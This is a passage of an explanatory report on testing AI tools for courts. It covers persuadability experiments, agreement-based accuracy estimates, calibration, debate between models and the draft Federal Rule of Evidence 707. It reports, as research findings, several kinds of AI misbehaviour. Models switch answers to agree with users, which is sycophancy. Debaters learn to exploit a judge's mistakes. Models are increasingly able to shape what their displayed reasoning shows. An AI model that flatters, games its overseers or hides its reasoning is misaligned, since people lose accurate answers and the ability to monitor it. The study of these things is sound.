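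|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last two columns) | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, without reasoning | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

Low persuadability is not always a sign of independent judgment. GPT-5 nano seems the hardest to persuade in the first column of results, but the quality of the advocates made little difference because the model barely distinguished good arguments from bad ones. Reversing the order changed its decision 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. When given only one side's arguments, it was usually persuaded.

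Some of the changes in the order test may be ordinary instability. When Gemini 3.1 Pro decided the cases without arguments, it gave its usual answer 92% of the time. At that rate, two runs of an identical prompt would disagree in roughly 8% to 15% of cases, which is enough to account for the 11% of its decisions that changed in the order test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time, so instability would explain at most 6 percentage points of the 18% that changed. The order of the arguments probably affected Claude's decisions.

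Arguing with a model can also change its answer for bad reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 11% of cases when the opposing argument came in a fresh prompt, but in 55% when the same argument came as a reply to its earlier answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. GPT-5.1 did not show the same pattern. If a chatbot changes its answer after a judge objects, that is weak evidence that the objection was right.

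### Persuasion by merit or by skill

Good arguments should move a judge. Courts hear both sides because a party may raise a point that the judge would have missed, and Suttle (2026) acknowledges in *Judge Dread?* that a hearing would be pointless if no argument could move the judge. The worry is that a model might favour whichever side has the more skilful advocate, which would give an advantage to people who can afford a better lawyer or AI system.

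The win rates alone don't show whether GPT-5.1 beat GPT-4o because it found better legal points or because it wrote more persuasively. Giving each advocate both sides at random balances the strength of the cases but not the quality of the legal points.

Suttle and Lillis tried to separate the effect of an argument's content from that of its presentation by giving advocates a summary of the arguments that lawyers had made in the real case. If only the legal points affected the judges' decisions, the summaries should have helped weak advocates catch up with strong ones. They did little to close the gap, which suggests that presentation mattered. Content also had some influence. When an advocate with the summary argued against the same model without it, the one with the summary won more often in all eight pairings, with win rates between 51% and 68%.

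Two law graduates also compared 180 pairs of arguments and chose the more persuasive one in each. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest overall, as the judge models did. Neither rated GPT-4o lowest, although the judge models consistently did. The judge models may have responded to features that lawyers do not value. But the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, barely more than chance, so their ratings are an unreliable standard for checking the judge models.

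A cleaner experiment would vary content and style separately, much as *Judge AI* varied precedent and sympathy. Researchers could write each argument in four versions, with or without its best legal point and in polished or clumsy prose. If removing the point changes the decision but making the prose clumsy does not, the decision depends on the argument's legal merit. If changing only the prose changes the decision, the writer's skill is affecting it.

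Another test would use cases with a clear answer. A good advocate on the right side should help the judge reach the correct result, so a high win rate there is harmless. But if a good advocate on the wrong side also wins more often than a poor one, the judge is deciding some cases on the advocate's skill instead of the merits. Suttle and Lillis deliberately chose hard cases, in which nobody can say which side was wrong.

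Nobody knows whether human judges are less persuadable, because no one has run the same experiment on them. According to The Irish Times' *AI 'judges' can be 'very persuadable', study finds*, Suttle and Lillis want anyone who evaluates an AI legal decision tool to measure and disclose its persuadability. A court could use that figure to compare tools, but it would need results for human judges to tell whether a tool makes the inequality between parties worse.

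### Comparing a model with a panel of judges

Another way to test a model without a correct answer is to compare it with many judges at once, as *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* did with 123 retired judges. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average. The paper acknowledges that nobody knows the correct sentence, but argues that a model that does better than the judges even by this modest standard must be closer to any plausible correct sentence.

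The argument works only if the model's own average matches the judges'. The average squared distance from the correct sentence has two parts:

average squared error = (average sentence − correct sentence)² + variance of the sentences

A model that always gave the judges' average sentence would have the same first part as the judges but no variance, so by this measure it would beat them whatever the correct sentence was.

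But suppose three judges give 4, 6 and 8 years, and a model always gives 5. The judges' average is 6 and their variance is 2.67. If the correct sentence is 6 years, the model does better, with a squared error of 1 against the judges' average squared error of 2.67. If it is 9 years, the judges do better, with 11.67 against the model's 16. So a model can be closer to the judges' average than a typical judge is and still be further from the correct sentence.

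The comparison also favours the model because its repeated answers resemble one judge deciding the same case many times, while the panel consists of 123 people with different views. A single judge, too, might vary less than the panel.

Less variation is still valuable in itself, since two people who commit the same crime in the same circumstances should get similar sentences. But if every court relied on one model that was too harsh, it would affect every defendant, whereas a harsh judge affects only that judge's own defendants.

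## Testing without an answer key: agreement, stated confidence and opposing argument

Asking one system the same question again cannot expose a mistake it makes every time. A different system might not make that mistake, so a tester can learn more by comparing several systems' answers. Under certain conditions, the tester can work out how accurate each system is from how often they agree.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

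Medical researchers have long faced this problem because many diseases have no perfect test. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate the error rates of several people who record the same facts about patients when nobody knows the correct answers. The procedure starts with a guess at those answers, such as the majority view. It uses the guess to estimate how often each observer errs, makes a new guess that gives the better observers more weight, and repeats these steps until the estimates settle.

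With three sources and yes-or-no questions, a tester can do the calculation by hand. Suppose three research tools answer the same questions, and p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares they get right. Suppose also that their errors are independent, and that each tool is as likely to err when the correct answer is yes as when it is no. Two tools agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the rate at which the first two agree is:

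a₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

which rearranges to:

2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

The same holds for the other two pairs. If tools 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, tools 1 and 3 on 66%, and tools 2 and 3 on 62%, the left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves only p₁:

(2p₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

So 2p₁ − 1 is 0.8, and the first tool is right 90% of the time. By putting this back into the other equations, the tester gets 80% for the second tool and 70% for the third, without having seen any correct answers.

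The equations have another solution, in which the tools are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, because the tools would agree just as often if they all reversed every answer. The tester therefore has to assume that the tools do better than guessing.

*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) drops the assumption that errors are equally likely in both directions. Its method needs only two tests, but both have to be given to two groups in which the disease is not equally common. From the results of two tuberculosis skin tests on 555 people in a school district and 1,322 at a sanatorium, Hui and Walter estimated that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. In 362 patients whose tuberculosis a laboratory culture had confirmed, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%. The match is encouraging, though the confirmed patients came from the same sanatorium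 study as the second group.

Computer scientists later applied the idea to software. In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2014), Platanios, Blum and Mitchell estimated the accuracy of competing programs to within a few percent on two real data sets.

Hui and Walter write that independence is a reasonable assumption for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. The assumption is less reasonable for two language models that learned from much of the same text.

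### When sources share their mistakes

Suppose that all three tools are right 70% of the time, but the first two run on the same model and always give the same answer. They agree with each other on every question and with the third tool on 58% of questions. The calculation becomes:

(2p₁ − 1)² = 1 × 0.16 / 0.16 = 1

The method rates the two copies at 100% and the third tool at 58%. It overrates the tools that repeat each other and underrates the only one that gives an independent answer.

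Partial overlap in the tools' errors also distorts the estimates. Suppose three tools are each right 80% of the time, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.39, where zero means the errors are independent and one means the tools always err together. Any two tools then agree on about 80% of questions, instead of the 68% expected with independent errors, and the method estimates each tool's accuracy at 89%. The tester can't see this error in the agreement rates, because three unknown accuracies can usually be made to fit three rates.

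With four sources, the tester has six agreement rates and four unknown accuracies, so a poor fit can reveal that some sources' errors overlap, but it doesn't reliably show which sources are involved. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four medical tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients. Standard checks detected a problem in 65% to 74% of the simulated data sets. But they identified the right pair of tests only 10% to 12% of the time, and wrongly suggested a link between the other two tests, which were unrelated, 50% to 65% of the time. A court's expert who removed the flagged pair would often remove the good sources.

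### How often language models make the same mistake

Different language models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the three wrong options at random. The overlap was greater between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key may account for part of this, since two accurate models that both answer a question correctly are counted as sharing an error if the key is wrong.

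The pattern also appears in law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models without search access on 305 multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A few questions were unfair, for instance because they referred to a document the models had not received, but there were only five questions that every model got wrong.

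A majority vote helps someone who has no answer key and so doesn't know which model is best. In Manrique and colleagues' study, a vote among all 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while a model picked at random would average only about 75%. They conclude that voting does not help because the best single model scored 90.5%, but that comparison assumes the user knows which model to pick. Shared errors made the vote far less accurate, since 15 independent models with the same average accuracy would produce a correct majority about 98% of the time.

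Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the loss as a number of independent votes. If k models have an average correlation of r between their errors, the panel is worth:

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Kohli had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and counted the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between pairs of models was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, a thousand models would be worth fewer than 2.6 independent votes.

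The panel was right on 72% of items, while independent voters with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. Weighted voting and Dawid and Skene's method closed at most 11% of that gap. Many of the sentences were ambiguous even to people, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

Agreement among the models was still informative. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time, compared with 72% for the panel overall. A judge who gets the same answer from several chatbots has some reason to be more confident in it, but should expect them to be unanimously wrong much more often than independent advisers would be.

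Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates e₁ and e₂, and r is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is:

e₁e₂ + r√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while keeping it at 0.36 and lowering each model's error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found a similar pattern in 15 models whose verdicts they read from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When the verdicts were read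 another way, it rose slightly.

Gorbett and colleagues also extend the search for contradictions to pairs of models. A tester asks both models about two statements, exactly one of which is true, such as "61 is below 72" and "61 is above 72". If both models accept both statements, they have accepted the same falsehood, and the tester can prove this without knowing arithmetic. A lawyer could do the same with "the deadline to sue has passed" and "the deadline to sue has not passed". The method misses cases in which both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because those answers look the same as confident, correct ones.

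Language models' forecasts may overlap even more than their answers about facts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some overlap is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast look wrong in the same direction. But a court that asked three language models whether a defendant would return for trial would probably learn little more than it would from asking one.

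### Whether a model knows when it is wrong

A single source can also help by indicating which of its answers are doubtful. Most language models will attach a percentage to an answer if the user asks for one. The percentages are calibrated if they match how often the model is right. Suppose a tester collects 1,000 answers with these results:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Actual accuracy | Gap |
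|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 55 | 55% | 5 points |
| 80% | 200 | 140 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 700 | 560 | 80% | 15 points |

The average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each row, is 13 percentage points. Researchers call this weighted average the expected calibration error. The bottom row would worry a court most, because a judge is least likely to check answers given with 95% confidence, and one in five of the answers in that row is wrong.

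Filling in the table requires an answer key, but a court could check a sample of answers once and then use the percentages on new questions of the same kind. Even then, the percentages may not help a judge decide which answers to check. A tool that attached 75.5% to every answer in this example would be perfectly calibrated.

The sample also has to match the questions judges will ask. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) reports that models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. A court that tested a tool on routine questions might conclude that its stated confidence was too low, and then trust it too much on a difficult appeal.

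Choosing the most accurate model does not guarantee that its stated confidence is reliable. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang (2026) asked 15 leading models 200 questions, some of them unanswerable, and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. They scored each model by the average squared difference between its stated confidence and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Several models scored worse than a system that guesses at random and states an accurately low confidence.

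Stated confidence did poorly in one legal test. Before the main experiment on missing holdings, Demir asked GPT-6 Luna to state its confidence on 1,000 items. When none of the listed holdings was correct, the model still picked one 60% of the time, and its confidence in these wrong picks averaged 91%. Its expected calibration error was 29 percentage points. Ignoring answers with confidence below 90% reduced the number of wrong picks, but Demir needed items with known answers to find that cut-off. A judge who asks a chatbot an ordinary question usually gets no confidence percentage.

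How well an answer fits the question cannot replace a confidence estimate. In the Colombian study, the models whose written answers addressed the question most directly tended to be less correct (a rank correlation of −0.46). With only 15 models, chance could produce a correlation of that size, but the results give no sign that direct answers are more often right.

### Measuring how much the answers vary

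Instead of asking a model how sure it is, a tester can ask the question several times and measure how much the answers vary. Comparing the wording would exaggerate the variation, because "two years" and "24 months" mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, a method that Farquhar and colleagues published in 2024, therefore first sorts the answers into groups with the same meaning. In its simplest form, with q for the share of answers in each group, it is:

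semantic entropy = −Σ q log₂ q

For example, a lawyer might ask an AI system ten times how long a client has to sue. If the answer is two years seven times, three years twice and four years once, the entropy is 1.16. If all ten answers mean the same thing, it is zero. A high figure is a reason for the lawyer to look up the rule.

Consistent answers are less informative than inconsistent ones, because a model that has learned a wrong rule may state it every time. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how often this happens on graduate-level science questions with four options. In a course assignment, 53 people asked models from the GPT-4.1 family each question 50 times. In 77% of cases, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time. That answer was right in only 52% of those cases, compared with 48% for the model's most common answer across all cases.

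Agreement among repeated answers was a more useful sign of accuracy for GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller model, when it reasoned step by step. Its most common answer was right 58% of the time overall and 72% of the time when agreement was high. These models are more than a year old and the questions were not legal, so the percentages are weak evidence about current research tools. But whether agreement indicates accuracy depends on the model, so a court would have to test each one on questions whose answers the court already knows.

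Comparing a tool's answers to the same question also reveals an omission only if some of the answers include the missing point. If the tool never retrieves the controlling precedent, it can give ten identical answers that all omit it.

A judge might instead look for signs of doubt in the reasoning that some models display before they answer. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. The displayed steps are therefore an uncertain record of how a model reached its answer.

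### Two models argue before a judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two equally capable models defend opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less picks the winner. Irving and colleagues assumed that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly.

A debate between models resembles an adversarial trial, in which each side has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. It could also reveal omissions, since citing a controlling case that the opponent left out would help a model win. This works only if at least one model finds the case, and two copies of the same model searching the same database may both miss it.

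*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the experiments on debate and concludes that early results depended on what the judge could see. Short debates about the content of a text did not make judges more accurate when the judges lacked full access to the information. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues gave the debaters a text that the judge could not read, and debate worked better than consultancy, in which a single advocate argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong models helped weaker judges in the same setting, especially when the researchers had made the debaters more persuasive. But when Kenton and colleagues gave the debaters no information that the judge lacked, debate did not consistently work better than letting the judge answer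 alone.

A judge who uses a research tool is often in the same position as the judges whom debate helped in the experiments, because the tool has searched thousands of decisions that the judge has not read. The experiments give less reason to expect debate to help when the dispute is about how to read a single statute that everyone has in front of them.

### What debate did for human judges

Carro and colleagues ran new experiments with 507 people. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about scientific and technological developments that few people know well. One pair concerned whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flights or only supported exploratory research. People chose the statement they believed, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 with three short turns each, and then chose again. The researchers balanced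 the groups so that about half the people started with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

| Procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, one person decides | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Single advocate, one person decides | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, majority vote of a group | 43.1% | 62.5% |

The improvements after debate were statistically significant, but the small drop after hearing a single advocate was not. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate helps people correct their beliefs, but the result for individuals is fragile. The percentages imply a group of only 92 people, so their 57.6% accuracy has a margin of error of about 10 points and may be no better than chance. They also started below 50%, so their accuracy would have risen towards 50% even if the debate had only confused them into guessing.

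People's confidence after a debate helped predict whether they were right. Among those who were at least 75% sure, 74% were right, compared with 61% of everyone in the pooled sample. Discussion did not improve accuracy. Groups of two to four people talked for up to ten minutes after reading the debate, and the share of correct answers went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Juries deliberate for much longer and have to reach a verdict, so this result is only weak evidence about them.

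### What debate did for model judges

A court or vendor might want a language model to judge the debates, because people are slow and expensive. Carro and colleagues tested this and got mixed results. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, debate raised accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% with Claude Sonnet 4, though that drop could be due to chance, and from 72.3% to 47.5% with the small model Gemma-3-4B.

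Discussion can lead a panel of AI judges to agree on a wrong answer. Carro and colleagues assembled panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and instructed some copies to start from a true belief about the topic and others from a false one. The copies read a debate and then discussed it. A copy that alone held the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a copy that alone held the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. This pattern reversed in panels of different models, and discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%. So if several models confer before they answer, a court should give their agreement less weight than agreement among models that answered separately.

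Better debaters do not necessarily make a debate more reliable. According to Carro and colleagues' review, models trained to win debates before a weaker model judge became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) compared debate with three other ways for a weaker system to supervise a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), but every method did worse as the stronger system improved.

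### Debate on legal questions

Carro and colleagues' questions were about science and technology. The persuasion experiment by Suttle and Lillis was closer to a legal debate, but the legal appeals it used had no agreed answer, so it can't show whether the arguments led the model judge towards the correct result.

The car accident case that Posner and Saran gave to GPT-5 would suit such a test better, because it has a clear correct answer, at least in the versions heard by a Wyoming court. Two models could debate whether the Kansas cap on damages applies, in front of people who do not know the rule. Researchers would record each person's answer before and after the debate, and compare the results with those from people who heard only one model or read only the legal materials. They would also need to pair strong advocates with weak ones, because debate assumes that the opponents are equally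 capable, and in a lawsuit they may not be.

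## What courts require before they accept AI output

When a party offers a program's output as evidence, the judge has to decide whether the method behind it is reliable enough for a jury to hear. American federal courts do this under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which covers expert witnesses. The party offering an expert has to show that four things are more likely true than not:

- the testimony will help the judge or jury
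- it rests on sufficient facts or data
- it comes from reliable principles and methods
- the expert applied them reliably to the case.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested five factors for judging a method. The Court had scientists in mind, but the factors translate fairly easily into questions about software:

| Daubert factor | What a judge would want to know about a program |
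|---|---|
| Testing | Has anyone run it on samples with known answers that resemble this one? |
| Error rate | How often was it wrong, and in which direction? |
| Peer review | Have outside researchers had a chance to criticise the method in print? |
| Standards | Do written procedures fix the version, the settings and the inputs? |
| General acceptance | Do specialists use it, apart from the people who sell it? |

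None of the factors has a fixed threshold, and a program's error rate can mislead a judge who doesn't know how the police used it. Suppose a facial recognition program wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 10,000. If the police compare a suspect with a single photo, a false match is unlikely. If they search 500,000 photos, they should expect about 50 false matches.

The "more likely than not" standard applies to the method's reliability, not to whether its answer is correct. A judge who finds a program only slightly more likely than not to be reliable can admit its output, and the jury may never learn how close the decision was.

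### Software that reads mixed DNA

When several people have handled a gun, their DNA overlaps, and an analyst often can't separate the profiles by eye. Programs such as STRmix and TrueAllele instead calculate a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(DNA data | suspect contributed) / P(DNA data | a stranger contributed instead)

A ratio above 1 points towards the suspect, and a ratio below 1 points away.

To validate such a program, a laboratory mixes DNA from volunteers in known amounts and has the program compare the mixture with people who contributed and people who didn't. In 2018, Jo-Anne Bright, one of STRmix's developers, and colleagues pooled such tests from 31 laboratories, covering 2,825 mixtures of three to six people. The program separated contributors from non-contributors less clearly when a person had left little DNA or when more people had contributed.

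It is much harder to test whether a very large ratio is the right size. If a program's ratios are correct, the average ratio among non-contributors can't exceed 1, because weighting each ratio by how often non-contributors produce that data cancels the ratio's denominator. So at most one non-contributor in 1,000 should get a ratio of 1,000 or more, and at most one in a million should get a ratio of a million or more. A laboratory can check the limit for ratios of 1,000 with several thousand comparisons, but directly checking a ratio in the tens of millions would take hundreds of millions of comparisons.

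In *United States v. Gissantaner*, a Michigan gun case, the program STRmix calculated that the DNA evidence was 49 million times more probable if the defendant had contributed to it than if he had not. The contributor in question had supplied only about 7% of the DNA. In 2016, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology had concluded that published tests supported such programs only for mixtures of up to three people in which the smallest contributor supplied at least 20%. A district judge excluded the result, but the Sixth Circuit reversed in 2021, citing among other things a study of about 300,000 non-contributors, roughly 99% of whom STRmix had correctly excluded.

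That study is good evidence that STRmix rarely points to the wrong person, at least for mixtures like those tested. It provides almost no evidence about whether the figure of 49 million is accurate, because so high a ratio would rarely occur by chance even if the program were badly calibrated. Among 300,000 strangers, a perfectly calibrated program would be expected to produce a ratio that high at most about 0.006 times, and a program that overstated every ratio a hundredfold would still be expected to do so less than once.

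Casework also involves uncertainties that a laboratory test can remove. A tester knows how many people contributed DNA to a sample, but a casework analyst usually has to estimate the number and enter it into the program. Crime-scene samples may have degraded, and relatives share DNA. In a 2021 draft review, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal measurement agency, found too little public data for outsiders to assess the reliability of DNA mixture interpretation.

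Two programs can also disagree about the same sample. In the New York murder case against Oral Hillary, TrueAllele gave an inconclusive result, while STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of about 300,000 pointing to Hillary. The judge excluded the STRmix result in 2016 because the laboratory that had tested the sample had not done its own validation of the program. Nobody could look up the right ratio to settle the disagreement, because a ratio depends on the model used to calculate it.

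### Access to the code

Defence lawyers sometimes ask to read a program's source code, and developers often refuse, saying it is a trade secret. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered the prosecution to give the defence access to TrueAllele's roughly 170,000 lines of code, on terms that kept the code secret.

Reading code does not reveal a program's error rate, so developers have a point when they argue that validation is a better test. But validation may miss a fault that only unusual samples trigger, and code review has found real problems. A defence expert who examined the Forensic Statistical Tool, a program developed by New York City, found that it dropped some data from its calculations without notifying the user. Valerie Caproni, a federal judge who now sits on the committee that drafts the evidence rules, made the code public in 2017.

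Most defendants never get as far as challenging AI output in court. For *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024), Angela Jin and Niloufar Salehi interviewed 17 people who work in public defence in the United States about forensic software such as DNA programs, facial recognition and gunshot detection. The interviewees struggled to find out how the tools were developed and used, and to find experts who could help. They also had to contend with judges and jurors who accepted the software's output uncritically.

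Seventeen interviews can't show how common each obstacle is. But the obstacles affect how Rule 702 works, because a judge will usually examine a method closely only if the other side objects. If the defence lawyer has no expert and doesn't know which version of the program the laboratory used, the judge may admit evidence from a weak method without a hearing.

### Experts who ask a chatbot

DNA programs have been tested for years on one task, but an expert who consults a chatbot usually cannot cite comparable testing. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a dispute over a family trust in Saratoga County, New York, an expert had used Microsoft Copilot to check a damages calculation. He could not recall what he had asked it or say which sources it had used.

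Judge Jonathan Schopf tested Copilot by asking it, on different court computers, what $250,000 invested in a particular Vanguard fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth in January 2021. The answers were $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and slightly more than $951,000. Schopf concluded that any variation called Copilot's reliability into question.

This is the repetition test from earlier, but here the question has one correct answer, so at least two of the three figures were wrong. They differ by only about 0.3%, though, which might not matter much in an estimate of damages. The missing prompt is probably the more serious defect, because without it neither the judge nor the other side could repeat the expert's work.

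Schopf held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before they offer it, and that the court should then hold a hearing on whether it is admissible. Because this was a trial court's ruling, it doesn't bind other judges. New York courts use the Frye test, which is older than the Daubert standard and requires that specialists generally accept the method.

Experts in later cases have made more basic errors. In January 2025 Laura Provinzino, a federal judge in Minnesota, excluded a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford researcher who studies technology and misinformation, because it cited articles that don't exist. Hancock had used GPT-4o while drafting it. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* describes a multimillion-dollar lawsuit in which an expert had used ChatGPT to help create his report.

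Courts elsewhere are also moving towards disclosure. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports that a British judge has told expert witnesses to be open about their use of AI, in line with a Civil Justice Council recommendation. Disclosure gives the other side a reason to ask about the tool, but the answers still depend on whether anyone has tested it.

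### Output that arrives without an expert

Rule 702 applies when an expert relies on AI. It does not clearly apply when a party offers the output directly, or through a witness who knows nothing about how the program works. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of a facial recognition result offered through someone who merely "pressed the button". Jesse Furman, a federal judge in New York, chairs the committee, which drafts changes to the federal evidence rules.

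The gap could matter to either side. Steptoe's *AI in the Courtroom* describes a hypothetical fraud trial in which the defence offers an AI-produced accounting report to rebut the government's theory. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) summarises a paper by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin with a more alarming example, in which a police officer testifies that ChatGPT concluded the defendant did it. No evidence rule squarely prevents such testimony.

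The committee responded by drafting a new Rule 707, which it published for comment in August 2025. Under that draft, "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's four requirements if the same conclusion would count as expert testimony coming from a person. After reading the comments, the committee redrafted the rule in May 2026. The new version covers "artificial intelligence" instead of machine-generated evidence and requires the party offering the output to notify the other side in advance. That party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output, but a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

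The redraft comes with an explanatory note, which lists what a judge would usually consider:

- whether the inputs are adequate, including whether the training data represents the population in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances
- what records the system keeps, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output
- whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it, and whether they and the other side have access to it
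- whether the other side has received enough information about how and why it works.

Several earlier disputes would look different under this list. The second item covers the issue argued in *Gissantaner* over the 7% contributor, and the third would have counted heavily against the expert in *Weber*.

Another passage of the draft's note would make language model output hard to admit. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should in most cases find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. The party can still succeed without that explanation by having an expert describe how the developer trained the system and by showing, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low.

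Even reliable output raises a problem at trial, because a lawyer can't cross-examine a program. The note suggests that the other side could attack the output with reports, experts or the system's earlier inconsistent answers, and that the judge consider telling jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. That instruction may do little, since a written warning about the risk scores in the experiment with Broward County defendants made no significant difference to people's predictions.

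### Objections to the rule

Some critics think courts don't need the proposed Rule 707. The Justice Department argued that Rule 702 already covers AI evidence and that the proposal addressed speculative future needs, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant for a similar reason, LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties already present AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

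A shortage of reported rulings does not settle this disagreement, because there will be no ruling if an officer describes a program's result and an overworked defence lawyer doesn't object. The interviews with public defenders suggest that this could happen fairly often, though they don't show that it does.

Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. The committee chose "artificial intelligence", which it defines as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set.

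This change may have created a new difficulty, because lawyers could now argue at length about whether a DNA program makes "predictions" or only performs statistical calculations. When the committee decided in 2024 to draft the rule, a program's conclusions about DNA samples were a standard example of what it would cover, as Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* (2024) reported. Roth's wording would avoid the argument, because the likelihood ratio a DNA program produces is a computer-generated conclusion whether or not it is also a prediction.

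The Washington Legal Foundation's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) raises the opposite worry, that the rule would let in more unreliable testimony. Because the rule sets out how to admit AI output without an expert, it might encourage parties not to call one. Roth answered that "the status quo already allows this". The American College of Trial Lawyers also supported the rule, arguing that it would stop parties from using AI to get around the safeguards for human experts, according to its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*.

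Who is right about Rule 707 depends on what judges do now. The rule could let in more AI output if judges mostly exclude it, but it would be stricter than current practice if they mostly admit it with a certificate that the computer record is genuine, because a genuine printout can still contain a wrong answer. The redraft normally requires an expert, which reduces the risk of letting more in, but it doesn't satisfy those who wanted an expert in every case.

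The source of the standards is also in dispute. One submission in the January hearing packet of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) urged the committee to write standards for machines instead of making judges adapt language meant for human experts. Furman points out that, under separate standards, AI evidence would face one set of rules when an expert testified and another when none did. The redraft compromises by repeating the requirements of Rule 702 in its text and putting most of the machine-specific material in its note.

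To solve the problem, Bellin would extend the hearsay rule, which generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them, to AI output. The existing exceptions would then determine which statements a court could admit. The committee considers hearsay law a poor fit because its remedy is to cross-examine the speaker. Bellin's approach would work well for the case of the officer and ChatGPT. For a facial recognition match, however, a judge would probably still have to ask whether the output is trustworthy, and so would again have to consider testing and error rates.

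### Where the proposal stands

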